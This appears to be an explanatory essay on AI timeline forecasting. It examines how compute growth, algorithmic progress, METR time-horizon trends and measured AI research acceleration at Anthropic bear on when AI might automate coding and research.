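The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on the measured trend in AI models' *time horizons* rather than on the brain. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project guesses what horizon would be enough to automate coding, then estimates the effective compute needed to reach it.

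| Model | What improves the algorithms | First median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Time alone | 2050 |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Labour and experiment compute | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Labour and experiment compute | 2034 |
| *AI 2027* time-horizon model, April 2025 | Labour alone | 2027–2028 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Labour, experiment compute and skill at choosing experiments | 2032 |

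The last two medians are for AI that can take over coding, an easier milestone than the others. METR's own extrapolation is simpler than any of these because it extends the horizon trend over time without using compute or algorithms as inputs.

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives a median arrival date in the late 2020s or early 2030s once it includes newer data, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than expected. A common driver would make both improve faster than expected together, but one case is weak evidence for it.

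The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, rather than treating data as a separate input. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, thought that modelling data properly would make the forecast somewhat later.

### If compute growth halves

Suppose half of AI progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms, and the growth rate of compute then halves. A forecaster who projects the two trends separately assumes algorithms will keep improving at their old rate, and so expects overall progress at 75% of its old pace. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, the overall pace falls to 50%. A milestone that was four years away at the old pace is now 5.3 years away in the first case and eight in the second.

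The first forecaster has made a kind of double-counting error. Compute contributes to progress both directly and through algorithms, but the forecaster treats the algorithmic contribution as an independent source that will continue without compute.

Connecting the trends doesn't always make the date later.

| Growth rate of compute | Years to the milestone, separate trends | Years to the milestone, algorithms follow compute |
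|---|---|---|
| Halves | 5.3 | 8 |
| Stays the same | 4 | 4 |
| Doubles | 2.7 | 2 |

If these three cases are equally likely, the median is four years either way, but the average rises from 4.0 to 4.7 years and the range more than doubles. So the direction of the error depends mainly on whether compute will grow slower or faster than before.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. If compute growth halves only after three years, the milestone arrives after 4.3 years with separate trends and after five years with connected ones. The difference is then eight months instead of almost three years.

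### A model in which compute drives both

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what full dependence would imply. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. ∝ means "is proportional to".

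Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay steady, the top and bottom must grow equally fast, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If algorithms get ahead of this pace, the remaining ideas are harder, so progress slows again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes only months at current growth rates.

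They then assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. In the model, this can happen only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produces the same percentage increase in the horizon. It follows that

growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

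where c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

The historical record alone can't confirm that algorithmic progress depends on compute. While compute was growing steadily, algorithms that improved with time alone would have produced the same straight-line trends. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need data from a period when compute growth changed.

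Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in several sizes but were built with nearly the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute. Most of the horizons were estimates from other tests. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after correcting for some models' inefficient balance of size and data.

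This supports the first equation but can't support the second, because the algorithms in a family stay the same. The dependence of algorithms on compute, which causes most of the extra delay in the forecast, is still an assumption.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's reported spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that this slowdown would delay a model that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and one that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown.

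One check added human researchers as an input, which made little difference. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Another check allowed the benefit of extra compute to shrink as models grow, for which the two families gave weak evidence. This raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The model doesn't account for AI speeding up research by doing researchers' work. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until that effect becomes large.

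### What the newer time horizons test

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the trend that Whitfill and colleagues had used. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

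A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month one multiplies it by ten. If c is constant, the exponential growth rate of compute must have almost doubled, for instance from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold. But Epoch AI's figures for late 2026 show OpenAI's spending on compute growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Even with better chips, compute would grow about sixfold a year at most. So something other than total compute made horizons grow faster, which counts against a fixed c.

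One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Companies started with very little of this training, so for a while it could grow much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the trend would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

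Changes in the tests may explain part of the difference. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It attributed most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

Individual measurements are also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March she called that much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her January prediction, although the tasks were harder.

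The new figures make the 2033 date look too late. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach that length around September 2027, before the compute slowdown in OpenAI's plans would begin. But because compute growth hasn't slowed sharply yet, we can't tell from these figures what would happen to horizons if it did.

The horizon also leaves out some skills that AI research needs. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If automated research needs this kind of judgement, a forecast based on the horizon alone will be too early.

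### Gains that appear only at large scale

Algorithms could depend on compute even if researchers needed no experiments to find them, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction, so treating them as independent overstated the total.

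The larger algorithmic gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Extending these curves to 2023 compute levels accounts for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more in larger runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gain.

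Researchers published the transformer in 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM grew as companies trained larger models, and standard estimates counted this growth as steady algorithmic progress. The estimates would therefore have shown some progress even in years when nobody found a better method. If compute had grown more slowly, this part of the measured progress would have slowed immediately, whereas having fewer experiments to learn from slows progress only after a lag.

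The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models. The transformers in the experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues also had to make assumptions about how past developers balanced model size and training data.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept the finding as conclusive evidence against a simple product of algorithms and compute. They illustrate the opposite extreme with

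capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then changes nothing until someone has more compute. In such a world, even a brilliant automated researcher would soon run out of useful things to do.

But they also suggest another explanation, that developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A company that expected to be short of compute would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. If growth stopped, researchers might concentrate on getting more from small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

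Nobody has tested this, but existing estimates suggest how much it could matter. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Gundlach's work, report that efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Measured in doublings per year, the small-scale rate is 44% of the large-scale rate. If compute stopped growing and developers changed nothing, algorithms might therefore improve at a little under half their usual pace. They would keep their full pace if algorithms and compute followed separate trends, and would eventually stop improving under the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If developers did redirect their effort, the rate could be well above 44% of the usual pace.

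### What a tenfold cut would do

In a 2026 calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a company that lost 90% of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly than one whose compute stayed constant (80% range 3.5 to 8), so six months of progress would take three years. The calculation models a cut in existing compute rather than slower growth, and the cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and training runs.

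The forecast depends on how the forecasting model treats compute that the company has already used. Suppose a company has put 100 units of compute into its best AI model, and its researchers then double the efficiency of training. The gain applies only to later training, so if the company uses ten more units, they count as 20, and its total effective compute is 120. If a tenfold cut leaves it only one more unit to use, the total is 102. A forecaster who multiplies all past compute by the new efficiency would instead put effective compute at 200 before any new training.

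Past training is a stock, and the cut reduces the flow of new training. Many timeline models, including the original AI Futures Model, multiply the whole stock by the latest efficiency. Applying the cut to the stock makes the slowdown too large, because the company seems to suddenly lose its existing models. Leaving the stock alone makes new algorithms seem to improve old training without retraining, and progress slows only by about half or less. The modified model instead applies each improvement only to later training.

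Right after the cut, progress is ten times slower. It then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving and make each unit of training worth more. The lasting slowdown N is

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

where r is the factor by which useful research effort falls, and β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Research effort falls by less than a factor of ten because it doesn't depend on experiments alone. If ideas never become harder to find, β is 0 and N equals r. If they become harder very quickly, N approaches 10, because the company can't make up for missing compute with better software. With β at 1, for example, a 3.6-fold loss of research effort gives a sixfold slowdown.

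The modellers estimated how strongly research depends on experiments by asking AI researchers, so the result depends partly on opinion. The largest source of uncertainty is the current pace of software progress. If compute were cut to a tenth two years before AI could automate coding, the median slowdown would be about fivefold. The simulation also treats training as one continuous run, although companies sometimes have to start again, which would take much longer with less compute.

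### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has published its reasons each time it changed its forecasts, so readers can see how much of each change came from dependencies between inputs. Besides the Automated Coder, it forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, its name for AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team.

| Update | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
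|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2030 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2032 (Lifland), Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031 (Kokotajlo) | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement in Kokotajlo's case |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Coding speed-ups and revenue added as evidence |
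| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December model gave later dates than the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's settings, the forecast for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat harder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of the change came from making software progress depend on experiment compute, and another from expecting slower growth in compute and staff. About two more came from estimating a smaller benefit from early automation, partly because the old model had ignored how research gets harder. Other settings accounted for the remaining year.

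Connecting algorithms to compute therefore added about a year, and it did so in a model that already expected compute growth to slow.

The AI Futures Project had previously estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. In the April revision, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated four months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the Automated Coder's forecast arrival forward by about six months. The revision did not draw directly on the dependence of algorithms on compute.

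By August, the forecasters were less willing to rely on horizons, since nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding. The AI Futures Project added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of about 20 times. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

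This estimate of AI speeding up research came partly from employees' own reports, and the overall forecast changed little. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which may explain part of any difference from earlier dates.

In the model, the date of the first milestone is also correlated with the speed of later progress. AI improved itself at least as explosively as in the median case of *AI 2027* in 17% of all the December simulations, but in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Some settings make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, and the modellers had also linked progress in coding to progress in choosing experiments. The correlation widens the range of dates for later milestones, because early starts tend to be followed by fast progress.

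Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was real. If coding takes longer to automate, companies will have far more compute by then, and progress could be extremely fast once it begins. This would be like the computing surplus in the brain emulation forecast, and it would make the correlation negative.

### The speed-up METR found at Anthropic

The November revision depended mainly on a finding by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and concluded that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was an internal score combining many tests, most with checkable answers. It had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report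 from 凤凰网.

METR guessed that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, since 80% of 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Lifland and colleagues used this figure. Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano also now expects very rapid progress soon.

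The finding also suggests that algorithmic progress can speed up to some extent without a matching increase in compute growth. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if compute were a strict bottleneck, more research labour would have made little difference. He considers that extreme view refuted because progress roughly doubled in speed while compute growth didn't.

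How far they can do so is less clear. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that progress might slow greatly if the best new methods work only in larger training runs. He also attributes some of the recent progress to reinforcement learning being unusually productive, rather than to AI doing research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. But a bottleneck is often hard to see until the other inputs have grown enough to reach it, as in chip production.

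Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, including the evidence for METR's conclusion about training compute. METR also described the 80% figure as a guess. If it were 40%, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.4 times instead of 1.7.

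An earlier calculation was more cautious. In September, Cunningham and colleagues asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff had reported working four times as fast with AI, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025. Spread evenly, that gain is only 9% a point, and the staff probably overstated it. Cunningham and colleagues expected the gain per point to rise as AI took over more of the work, so METR's later result doesn't contradict them.

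### Why some forecasters expect a longer wait

The researcher Ege Erdil still expects full automation to take much longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Erdil argued in 2025 that research labour can't replace the compute needed for experiments, so AI researchers would soon run short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other works that Erdil co-wrote in support of a similar view. One estimated that returns to software research have historically been too low to sustain an acceleration without help from other sources. The other described high-quality data as a possible bottleneck.

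METR's finding weakens the first argument, at least for a doubling in speed, but does little to weaken the others. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, where software can easily generate practice data, but full automation also includes work where good data is scarce.

Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters much more in a forecast like Erdil's than in one for 2027. Suppose compute growth halves three years from now, and half of progress comes from algorithms, as in the earlier example. A milestone 12 years away at today's pace would then arrive after 15 years if algorithms kept improving at their current rate, and after 21 if their progress slowed along with compute growth. A milestone less than three years away would arrive on the same date in both cases.
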